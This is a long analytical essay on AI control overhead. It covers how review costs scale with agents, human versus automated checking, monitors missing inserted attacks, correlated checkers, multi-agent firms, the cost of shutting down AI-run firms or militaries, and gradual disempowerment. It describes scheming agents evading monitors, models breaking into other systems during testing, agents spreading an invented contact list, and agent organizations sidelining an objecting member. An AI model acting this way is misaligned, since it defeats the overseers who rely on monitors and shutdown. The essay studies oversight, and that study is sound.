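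None of these measures makes companies wait before building a more powerful model, and waiting may be the heaviest burden of keeping AI under control. In Redwood Research's example, a careful company falls three months behind a reckless rival because it stops to set up safeguards. If both had to spend those months on safeguards, neither would fall behind, so companies could accept a delay together that none would accept alone.

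Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something like this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the proposal and promised to match that commitment.

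Placing evaluators inside companies is the cheapest of the three steps, but it could make the second, a shared pace, possible. Companies cannot keep to a shared pace unless each can tell whether the others are doing so, and an evaluator inside a rival could report that the rival had started a training run early. The companies would also need to agree on what counts as too fast, and competition law may limit what they can agree to without a government's approval. The White House accord, which both companies signed 17 days after the essay appeared, commits them to meet regularly about safety standards, but none of its four layers limits how quickly they build new models.

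## Whether oversight costs grow faster than the work overseen

Even if a law made every company use control, each would still have to pay for it. A firm with ten times as many agents can spend ten times as much on overseeing them if it also produces ten times as much. But control becomes unaffordable if the cost of overseeing each unit of work keeps rising. Pessimists expect this because AI makes work cheap while people still have to check it, whereas optimists expect AI to do most of the checking too.

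### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini and colleagues set out the pessimistic view as an economic model. The economy consists of many tasks, and having an AI agent do one of them costs

c_A = i/K,

where i is how hard the task is to automate, from 0 to 1, and K is the amount of computing power available. Companies automate a task if this is less than w, the wage they would pay a person to do it. Having a person check the result costs

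c_H = wt/S,

where t is the time until the result becomes clear and S is the reviewer's experience. A company can afford the check if it costs less than B, the most the company is willing to spend on it.

A programmer finds out almost at once whether a program runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. A reviewer is responsible for the decision throughout that wait, even without spending the time checking it, and this responsibility is counted as a cost in the model. Experience helps because an expert can often tell early how a decision will turn out.

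Computing power can grow much faster than experience. Suppose agents can do 40% of tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check half of the easy-to-automate tasks and half of the hard ones. Agents then do 20% of all tasks unchecked. If doubling computing power lets agents do 80% of tasks, and people can still afford to check only half, the unchecked share rises to 40%.

Each check could also become more expensive. People gain experience partly by doing routine work. In the model, if agents take over half of that work and no other training replaces it, people's experience eventually falls by half and each check costs twice as much. Hiring better experts may not help, because their pay can rise faster than their speed. An expert who checks work four times as fast but earns eight times as much costs twice as much per check. The experts' corrections can also become training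 data that helps developers automate more tasks.

The two costs sort tasks into four zones:

| Zone | Can agents do the task cheaply? | Can people afford to check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No |
| Human artisan | No | Yes |
| Pure tacit | No | No |

Mathematical proofs can fall in the safe industrial zone, because people can check a proof without knowing how the AI found it. Long-term business strategy can fall in the runaway risk zone, because an agent's plan might improve the next few quarterly results and the company might not discover for years that the plan was bad.

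A company may use agents in the runaway risk zone anyway, because it bears only part of the risk. Suppose a proper check of an agent's work costs $30 and prevents an expected loss of $50. Society is $20 better off with the check. But if the company bears only a fifth of the loss, the check saves it $10, so it is $20 better off without the check. The check would save the company money only if it bore more than 60% of the loss. A company's checks also help other companies by producing tools and knowledge about how agents fail, but nobody pays the company for that benefit.

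Catalini and colleagues do not measure how fast either cost is changing. Their model also covers honest mistakes, so it describes a larger cost than control overhead. Part of their conclusion follows from their definitions. Once a machine can reliably do a check, such as running an automated test on new software, they count that check as ordinary work rather than verification. Verification then includes only the checks that people must do, so human time necessarily limits it. The model can't show how much checking will still require people, which is what optimists dispute.

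### From 125 reviewers to 1,250

Suppose an organization has N agents, each of which takes a actions a day. An automated monitor refers a share f of these actions to people, who spend m minutes on each. If reviewers work eight hours, or 480 minutes, a day, the number the organization needs is

R = N × a × f × m / 480.

Anthropic's busiest internal platform has about 30,000 agents. If each took 200 actions a day, they would take 6 million in total. If the monitor referred 0.1% of those actions and each referral took ten minutes to review, the 6,000 daily referrals would require 1,000 hours of review, enough work for 125 people. With ten times as many agents, the company would need 1,250 reviewers, unless the monitor could cut referrals to 0.01% of actions.

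This calculation assumes one reviewer for every 240 agents, so the number of reviewers grows exactly as fast as the number of agents. Review takes more time per action only if people have to look at a larger share of the actions or spend longer on each. Both are plausible. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that let them act directly, for example by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent that can make payments needs closer watching than one that can only look things up. Longer and more complicated tasks also take reviewers longer to understand.

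Review can become a bigger burden even if neither of these things happens. If a reviewer costs $500 a day, 125 of them cost $62,500, or about $2 per agent. That adds about 10% to the cost of an agent that costs $20 a day to run, but it doubles the cost of one that costs $2. Cheaper agents do not in themselves raise the cost of review relative to the value of the work. But competition tends to push prices down towards costs, and if customers pay less for the agents' work, review will take up a larger share of its value.

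Anthropic's actual referral rate is far lower than the assumed one. About 50 cases a week reach people, roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions by its monitor. At ten minutes each, those cases would take one person about eight hours a week. That is a negligible amount of work, but a monitor that refers so few cases might be missing some that people would have caught.

More referrals would not necessarily make the company safer. Suppose six of the 6 million daily actions in the example are harmful, and the monitor refers all six along with 5,994 harmless ones. Someone who handles 48 referrals a day would see a harmful one about once a month, and would have to recognize it among nearly 1,000 false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity teams already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones.

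Many referrals that turn out to be real problems will not involve scheming. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor that Google DeepMind used to analyse a million coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged happened because an agent had misunderstood its instructions or was too eager to finish the job. Only part of the reviewers' pay therefore counts as control overhead.

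The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping records. Srikumar and Nguyen think it is impractical for a company to log every step its agents take. The calculation also treats each action separately, so it leaves out any cost of watching how agents affect one another.

### One company's response to three times as much code

Software companies already have to handle large amounts of AI-generated work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, based on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

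By April 2026, the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI may not explain the whole increase. After adjusting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

The company's total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The kind of review they received changed a great deal:

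| Type of review | Share of pull requests before | Share by the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer was doing roughly as much careful review as before, and most of the extra pull requests got an approval without comment or only an automated check.

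The company therefore kept its oversight costs down by having people do less oversight per change. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts that companies will do this when checking is expensive. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI programming tool, came to about $19 per pull request in April 2026. A reviewer paid $100 an hour would cost that much in less than 12 minutes. The $19 excludes the developer's own time, but it is still easy to see why a company would economize on review.

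Two measures provide evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. But these measures are very weak evidence about control, because they could easily miss a hidden security flaw. He and colleagues also point out that the company was unusually well suited to using AI, with no limits on its use and many new projects, and that developers chose for themselves when to start.

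Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people made with AI help received no reviews or comments from anyone else. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They conclude that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

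Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit whose cost need not rise with that volume. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work on it until they could. If a company's staff didn't properly understand 10% of its projects, auditing 30 projects at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of these, whether the company had 1,000 projects or 100,000. A small sample can reveal a widespread problem, but it would almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage among a million actions. A company worried about scheming still needs something to check nearly every action that could do serious harm.

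### How carefully people check

A company that counted only the time spent on final code review would miss much of the work of overseeing agents and underestimate its cost. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits on their agents in advance, planned the work with them, watched them do it and reviewed the results.

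The developers also took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe their oversight as "efficient, not perfect". Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, but most interviewees used agents every day and were probably better placed than most to notice mistakes.

Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve them without reading them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests switched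 off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which part of their behaviour it was studying. In each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

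The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to show that its agent can safely interrupt people less often. Still, the drop in performance is worrying if a person is expected to handle 48 referrals a day. Spending ten minutes on each should help, but only if reviewers use the time to investigate.

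In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents also makes people worse at it over time. Someone who rarely has to intervene loses track of what the system is doing and gets little practice at the work, so they are least prepared when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and much of the evidence still comes from automation other than AI agents. Some direct evidence comes from programming. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers learned a new programming library, and those who used AI became worse at understanding code and finding errors in it.

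This would push up costs in the way Catalini and colleagues predict, because less experienced reviewers take longer to check the same work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue, and making agents pause at important moments. These measures might well work, but they take time, so an organization would have to spend more on control just to keep its reviewers from getting worse.

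### Letting machines check machines

Human review did poorly in Anthropic's experiment, but the results are encouraging for the optimistic view. The automated checker caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, and its performance did not decline during a session. It also needs little extra computing per action. Business users who switched to automated checks completed about 25% more pull requests, but they chose to switch, so other differences may explain some of the gain. If the result holds up, replacing human approval with an automated check can reduce both risk and overhead.

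AI agents are in some ways easier to oversee than people. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave detailed records of their work, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. They add that automating routine research could give researchers more time for oversight, although companies might have them use that time to build more powerful models.

Automated checks can also become much cheaper. Anthropic uses filters called constitutional classifiers to stop people from misusing its models, for example to get help with a dangerous weapon. The first version raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company has since cut the extra cost to about 1%. The newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a light check on every exchange and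 a more expensive one only on those the light check flags.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the light check adds 0.5% to the cost of running the model, and the expensive check adds 25% to the cost of each exchange it examines. If the light check flags 2% of traffic, the total extra cost is

0.5% + (2% × 25%) = 1%.

The total would be 5.5% if it flagged 20% of traffic and 25.5% if it flagged everything. The saving depends on whether a lightweight check can identify most traffic as harmless.

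Developers can reduce the cost in other ways. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that using a separate small model as a safety filter would add about 25% to the cost of running a larger one, but found that it could cut the added cost sharply by reusing calculations the larger model had already made. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor agents more closely when the stakes are higher. An agent that summarizes meetings needs much less attention than one that checks whether loans comply with the law. Shah and Flynn would check low-risk, reversible actions after they happen and hold up only the most dangerous actions, which would reduce both delay and computing.

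These savings suggest that some current estimates of control overhead are too high. OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% for monitoring is close to what Anthropic's first classifiers cost. If OpenAI could use a check that adds 0.5% to select 5% of the work for its current monitoring, the total extra cost would fall to 1.5%. But this would be an improvement only if the check reliably picked out the actions that mattered.

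### Why misuse filters say little about scheming

Filtering for misuse is easier than monitoring for scheming. A misuse filter mostly has to detect requests and answers about a limited set of dangerous subjects, and developers can write as many training examples as they need. Sabotage by an AI agent might involve ordinary-looking actions that are harmful only because of where or when they happen. Developers also have few real examples of scheming to learn from. A check that takes little compute may be good at recognizing dangerous chemistry but unable to tell a careless code change from a malicious one.

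The cheap check also limits what the whole system can catch. If it flags 95% of harmful actions, the other 5% never reach the expensive check, however good that check is. Missing 5% is tolerable when someone is trying to extract information a piece at a time, because the cheap check has several chances to catch them, but much less so when one missed action could let an AI system disable its safeguards.

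Some of Anthropic's more relevant evidence comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which tested the automated checker by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming work. The checker missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic says these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% does not apply to ordinary use. It also may not apply to an AI system scheming to pursue its own aims, which might behave quite differently from Apollo's examples.

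A second checker helps only if it catches harmful actions that the first misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both, and if they miss the same actions, 10% still do. The company pays the same for the second checker in all three cases.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated checker let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers would have blocked about 16 of these if their mistakes had been independent of the checker's, but they blocked only 6, probably because some commands were harder for anyone to recognize as dangerous. Using both together would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89% to only 89.6%.

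Two AI models from the same company could have even more in common, because developers often train their models on similar data in similar ways. A company could then mistake falling verification costs for greater safety, a false confidence that Catalini and colleagues warn about. If the models are scheming, the checkers might let harmful work through on purpose. A company can reduce these risks by using a weaker, trusted model as the checker, as Redwood Research proposes, or one from another developer. But a less capable model may need more human help as the agents improve, and a rival's model may be expensive or unavailable.

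Srikumar and Nguyen quote Google's expectation that, as its agents improve, "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". Oversight could become more expensive even if every existing check became cheaper, because more capable agents may need additional checks. Anthropic's savings show how quickly a company can make a check cheaper once it knows what to look for, but not what it would cost to detect harm that nobody has learned to recognize.

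### The cost of staying equally safe

Pessimists and optimists can both explain the evidence so far because most of it measures cost but not safety. The software company that He and colleagues studied kept its review costs down, but nobody knows how much protection it gave up. To settle the disagreement, a company would have to measure the total control overhead per unit of work, at a constant level of safety, across several generations of models.

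The invented figures below show why safety has to stay constant. A company spends 5% of its output on control with each new model, and a test team measures the share of dangerous actions that get past the safeguards.

| Model | Overhead the company pays | Dangerous actions missed | Overhead needed to keep misses at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Third | 5% | 20% | 15% |

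The company's accounts would show a stable cost, but the cost of staying equally safe would have tripled. If the last column stayed at 5% or fell, the optimists would be right, at least for these models.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar measurement for ordinary reliability. It tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records and calculated how many answers a person would have to review to reach a given level of accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach 76% accuracy, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. One system can therefore need about a third more human review than another with nearly the same accuracy on a standard test.

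This method would need changes before it could measure control. The systems in the test state their confidence in each answer, which can help people decide what to review. This helps when an AI system makes honest mistakes, but a scheming one could claim to be certain about the work it least wanted checked. The *Control Tax* paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, offers a way to estimate the cost of monitoring at a given level of safety.

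Monitoring is only part of the overhead, so a company would also have to record the time its staff spend on oversight and its agents spend waiting for approval. To estimate how much work its restrictions prevent, it could give agents the same tasks with and without them in a secure test environment and compare the results. It should also measure work by its value rather than by the number of actions. Otherwise, an agent that took twice as many steps to do the same job would seem to cost half as much to oversee.

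The hardest part of measuring how oversight costs grow is keeping safety constant. Chan and colleagues propose that companies tell an AI system to try to sabotage research and see whether their usual oversight catches it. The test would have to become more demanding with each generation, because attacks that challenged one model's safeguards might be far too easy for the next model's. Even then, Redwood Research would put the real risk at several times what the test suggested. A gradual rise in cost could be hard to distinguish from a change in test quality, but a tripling over two or three generations would be difficult to miss.

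## Large firms run by AI agents

A monitor that judges each action separately can miss harm that several actions cause together. Suppose one agent moves all of a factory's orders to the cheapest supplier, and another halves the factory's stock of spare parts. Both save money and stay within their limits, but the factory now has to stop whenever that supplier delivers late. To prevent this, a monitor or a person has to consider the two decisions together. The cost of controlling a large firm may therefore depend on how its agents interact as well as how many it has.

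### Half a million pairs

A firm with n agents has

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs of agents. Each agent could deal with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. If a firm watched every pair, and each pair cost the same to watch, having ten times as many agents would make oversight about ten times as expensive per agent. Some harm also takes three or more agents, and 1,000 agents could form about 166 million groups of three.

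In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that are safe individually do not necessarily make a safe system. Investigators sometimes cannot trace a harm to one decisive step because it came from "many individually reasonable actions". A company can look for such problems by testing all its agents together in a realistic setting. It has to repeat the tests because agents adapt to one another and the same starting point can lead to different results. Reid and colleagues warn that the computing cost can become prohibitive.

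Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A firm that monitored only the messages between its agents would have missed part of how this mistake spread.

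### What divisions save and what they cost

Few organizations let everyone deal with everyone else. Suppose a firm puts its 1,000 agents into 20 divisions of 50, and only one coordinator in each division can deal with other divisions. Each division has 1,225 pairs of agents, which makes 24,500 in total, and pairs of coordinators add another 190. The firm then has 24,690 pairs to watch, about 5% of the 499,500 it would have if every agent could deal with every other. If it doubles in size by adding 20 more divisions, it has 49,780 pairs, so the number per agent hardly changes. Oversight of interactions can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the firm, provided that divisions stay small and agents in different divisions don't interact through shared files.

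A firm can also limit what passes through each channel. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand work to one another on fixed forms instead of in free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the blank fields would make the agent stop and ask. Forms add little expense, but they have no space for problems their designers didn't anticipate.

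Limiting contact within a team can improve or worsen its work, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with small teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The table shows the teams' results relative to a single agent on two of the tasks.

| How the team communicates | Extra computing for coordination | Financial analysis | Planning in a game |
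|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately | 58% | +57% | −70% |
| Through a central coordinator | 285% | +81% | −50% |
| All agents talk to one another | 263% | +75% | −42% |
| Coordinator plus some direct contact | 515% | +73% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read company filings while another follows the news. The planning task was a short series of steps that each depended on the last, so dividing it only created extra work. A central coordinator produced the best results in financial analysis, and a firm could use the same coordinator to check its agents' work. But using a coordinator took about 2.4 times as much computing as leaving the agents to work separately.

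Coordinators also seemed to stop mistakes from spreading. By one measure, which estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, to only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent across the team structures. The teams had at most about four agents, so the results are weak evidence about a firm with 1,000.

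Dividing the work can also cause harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 business tasks to single agents and to organizations of agents. Ten of the tasks asked for consulting proposals on problems where US regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. Organizations built from Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published standards for Claude less closely. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from organizations, gave the organizations' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

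Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore ethical questions that a single agent would have considered. When an agent did object, the others sometimes stopped emailing it and carried on. Shen and colleagues tested 90 different organizations of 3 to 16 agents and found that their structure made little difference. Adding reviewers alone did not make the organizations as ethical as a single agent either.

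Using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, helped more. It reduced the ethics gap in the consulting tasks from 0.48 to about 0.05, but did not reduce the gap at all when the agents had to build a system for recommending news. The researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. These results are good evidence that a firm has to test its agents together, but not that organizations of agents always behave worse. The experiment did not test for scheming, and a firm would need much of this testing even if it trusted its agents completely. Most of the expense is therefore verification cost rather than control overhead.

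Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents across parts of the business. The cost of monitoring interactions between agents in a large AI-run firm is still mostly theoretical. That cost will be harder to limit when AI-run firms deal with one another, because a firm normally can't inspect another's agents or reverse a completed deal on its own.

### Firms that are too expensive to stop

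Redwood Research's case for control relies on companies shutting down an AI system once they catch it doing something dangerous. But hospitals, banks or government departments may depend on an AI-run firm, and shutting it down would hurt them too.

Let p be the chance that the firm's agents will cause a disaster if they keep running, L the loss from that disaster, and D the cost of stopping them. If stopping them would prevent the disaster, it is worth doing when pL is greater than D, or

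p > D/L.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gives a rough idea of how large D could be. CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many customers had to repair their computers by hand. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

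Suppose stopping an AI-run supplier would also cost $5.4 billion, and letting it continue could lead to the $200 billion disaster in the earlier break-even example. A government should then stop the firm if the chance of disaster is above 2.7%. For a firm that would cost only $50 million to stop, the threshold is 0.025%. If customers came to depend on the larger firm ten times as much, its threshold would rise to 27%. A monitor might catch one ambiguous but suspicious action, which could justify stopping the small firm but not the large one.

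Unlike in the CrowdStrike outage, the government could warn customers before a deliberate shutdown and close the firm in stages, which would reduce the damage. But the shutdown could last for months, and the $5.4 billion figure leaves out smaller companies and public services. The people in charge might also decide badly, because they would see the damage from a shutdown immediately but might never find out whether they had prevented a disaster.

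Customers can make a shutdown cheaper by keeping a second supplier ready. If this cut the cost from $5.4 billion to $1.4 billion, the threshold would fall from 2.7% to 0.7%. Paying for the second supplier would count as control overhead. The second supplier would be little use if it ran on the same AI model as the first, since a fault in the model could force both to stop.

The firm also needs to know that its agents have stopped. Reid and colleagues warn that agents started by another agent may keep running after that agent shuts down. They recommend passing the shutdown command down to every agent and giving each one a time limit in case the command fails. These measures cost little compared with interrupting service to customers.

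### What directors would still do

Under US law, the authority to shut down an AI-run firm normally belongs to people. Delaware, for example, requires every company director to be human. Directors must also pay some attention to how the company runs. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, a large company's board has had reason to think it must at least set up a system for monitoring whether the company obeys the law.

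Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that these duties will require less and less of directors as machines improve. He imagines a company whose tax software reads new tax laws and updates its own advice. At first, the directors may need human specialists to check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, the directors could fulfil their duty by making sure it stays better, perhaps just by confirming that the company has installed the latest version. Nobody expects an accountant to check a calculator's sums by hand, and the law already lets directors rely on subordinates they have good reason to trust.

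The argument also applies to monitoring. If machines become better than people at noticing problems in a company, human monitoring adds little, and Fagan thinks its erosion is "just a matter of time". Directors would then act more like trustees, who protect property but make few business decisions. He also suggests that owners could move routine operations into separate companies that follow fixed rules. The founder of a limited liability company, a flexible form of US business, might even be able to hand its management to software and then withdraw, although US law may dissolve a company with no members.

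Fagan's argument is convincing for honest mistakes but much weaker for scheming. A long record of correct answers is a good reason to trust a calculator, which has no aims of its own, but not to trust a system that might be scheming. The directors would need evidence that the monitor would still work if the firm's agents, or the monitor itself, were misaligned. Courts could treat that evidence as part of a good reason for trust, but Fagan is only predicting where the law may go.

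Fagan cites another legal scholar's view that boards must keep some power to overrule AI systems. That power is of little use if directors cannot tell when to use it, so an AI-run firm might have to pay for independent tests and for staff who understand its operations well enough to advise the board. The firm's own machines could apparently do the staff's work better, and rivals would be glad to avoid the expense.

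### Losing influence without any scheming

People could lose most of their influence over society in the same way, by handing over one decision after another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI system hides its aims or tries to seize power. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. A government that depends on taxing its citizens, for example, has to keep them reasonably productive and cooperative.

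AI could remove that second reason. In the US, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, a smaller share of income will go to workers, and businesses will have less reason to produce what workers want. Governments could tax AI companies and pay people an income, but this would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer relied on them. Wealthy AI companies could also use their money to influence the government.

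This could happen even as living standards rise. If an economy triples in size while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 20%, workers can still buy as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. They also describe a worse possibility, absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

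Control would not prevent any of this, because it stops AI systems from doing what their operators would forbid, and here the operators want each step. A company wants its agents to replace expensive staff, and a government wants them to run its services more cheaply. A monitor could examine every action and correctly find no sign of scheming. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about alignment, noting that each AI system may do what its instructions require while society as a whole drifts away from what people want.

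Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring this drift, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. Governments could also reserve certain decisions for humans or limit what AI systems can own. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and the limits will not work well unless many countries adopt them.

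The argument includes no estimate of how quickly people would lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to change their laws, although AI that could already do most jobs would meanwhile keep displacing workers. Ownership also matters more than the argument implies. If most people held shares in AI companies, they could lose their wages and still have money and votes at shareholder meetings. But shares are unequally distributed today, and shareholders who relied on AI for advice could face the same problem as Fagan's directors.

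### Confining strict control to AI development

Applying strict control to every AI-run firm would be extremely expensive, but Shlegeris doubts that it would be necessary. He thinks most of the risk from scheming by early transformatively useful AI comes from developers that use AI internally to build more AI. Agents that do this work need access to computing power and to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They could misuse that access to run unmonitored copies of themselves. Developers would also lose a great deal by doing the work without AI. He thinks that in most other jobs, a company can make an AI system safe just by restricting what it can access.

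Suppose strict control adds 10% to the cost of an agent's work, while ordinary restrictions add 1%. If AI development made up 2% of all the work that agents do, the average overhead would be

(2% × 10%) + (98% × 1%) = 1.18%.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much money Shlegeris's approach could save. He did not fully argue for the claim, and he limited it to early systems and developers that make a reasonable effort, perhaps by spending 10% of their budgets on preventing catastrophes.

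The incidents of 2026 mostly fit his view. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems during training or testing by their developers, not during ordinary business use by customers. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers have the most capable models and are probably better than their customers at noticing such incidents.

How much AI-run firms affect Shlegeris's claim depends partly on when they become common. In a discussion of the claim, one participant could imagine early transformatively useful AI arriving after AI had more than quadrupled the world economy, or before it had raised output by 10%. In the second case, there would be few large AI-run firms when strict control first became important, and the claim would probably hold.

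Even if AI-run firms are already everywhere, control stays affordable for many of them. An insurance company that rents its agents from a developer has no access to the model's weights. It can let one agent read claims and another make small payments, without giving either access to much else. The developer can also watch for signs that the agents are trying to escape. But the company will forgo some useful work. Reid and colleagues found that firms already restrict customer-facing agents quite tightly, and that this makes the agents less flexible at solving problems.

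The claim is much weaker for an AI-run firm that operates data centres or installs security software on millions of computers. Its agents would need broad access to do their jobs, so restricting them would defeat the purpose of using them. Any very profitable AI-run firm could also buy computing power and start developing AI itself. A rule that applied only to companies calling themselves AI developers would not cover these firms. Strict control should apply wherever agents can reach model weights, large amounts of computing power or systems that many other organizations depend on.

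If firms like these did another 20% of all agents' work, the average overhead in the example would rise from 1.18% to 2.98%, still less than a third of the 10% overhead of strict control everywhere. A government would also have to make sure it could stop these firms without doing too much harm, since even strict control does little good if nobody dares to act on the results. Gradual disempowerment would remain a danger, as it would even with strict control at every firm in the economy.

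## Militaries under AI direction

A government that shuts down an AI-run firm loses the firm's services for a while, but one that shuts down its AI-run forces in the middle of a war may lose the war. Let p again be the chance that the AI systems cause a disaster if they keep running, and L the loss from that disaster. If stopping them would raise the chance of defeat by d, and defeat would cost W, stopping them is worth it only if

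p > dW/L.

Suppose that stopping a military's AI systems adds 20 percentage points to the chance of defeat, and that the country's leaders think defeat would be half as bad as the disaster that stopping them would prevent. The leaders should stop the systems only if the chance of disaster is above 10%, compared with 2.7% for the AI-run supplier in the earlier example. *Ten people on the inside* describes an "existential war" in which defeat would be as bad as an AI takeover. With the same 20-point increase in the chance of defeat, the threshold in that war would be 20%.

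Armed forces have the same reason as competing firms to drop safeguards that slow them down, and they have a harder time reassuring one another. Companies publish test results and let some auditors in, while armies keep their safeguards secret. Even inspections might not help much, because an inspector could examine an autonomous weapon in peacetime and still not know how its owner would use it in a war. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) explains that some weapons can already choose and attack targets by themselves, and that only military policy keeps a person in charge of them. Cautious planners will probably assume the worst about the enemy and relax their own rules.

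No court can fine a great power for loosening human control over its military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and in 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. A group of government experts was still discussing draft text in 2025. Just Security reports that the agenda's core goals remain unmet, largely because countries disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

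### Twenty seconds to respond

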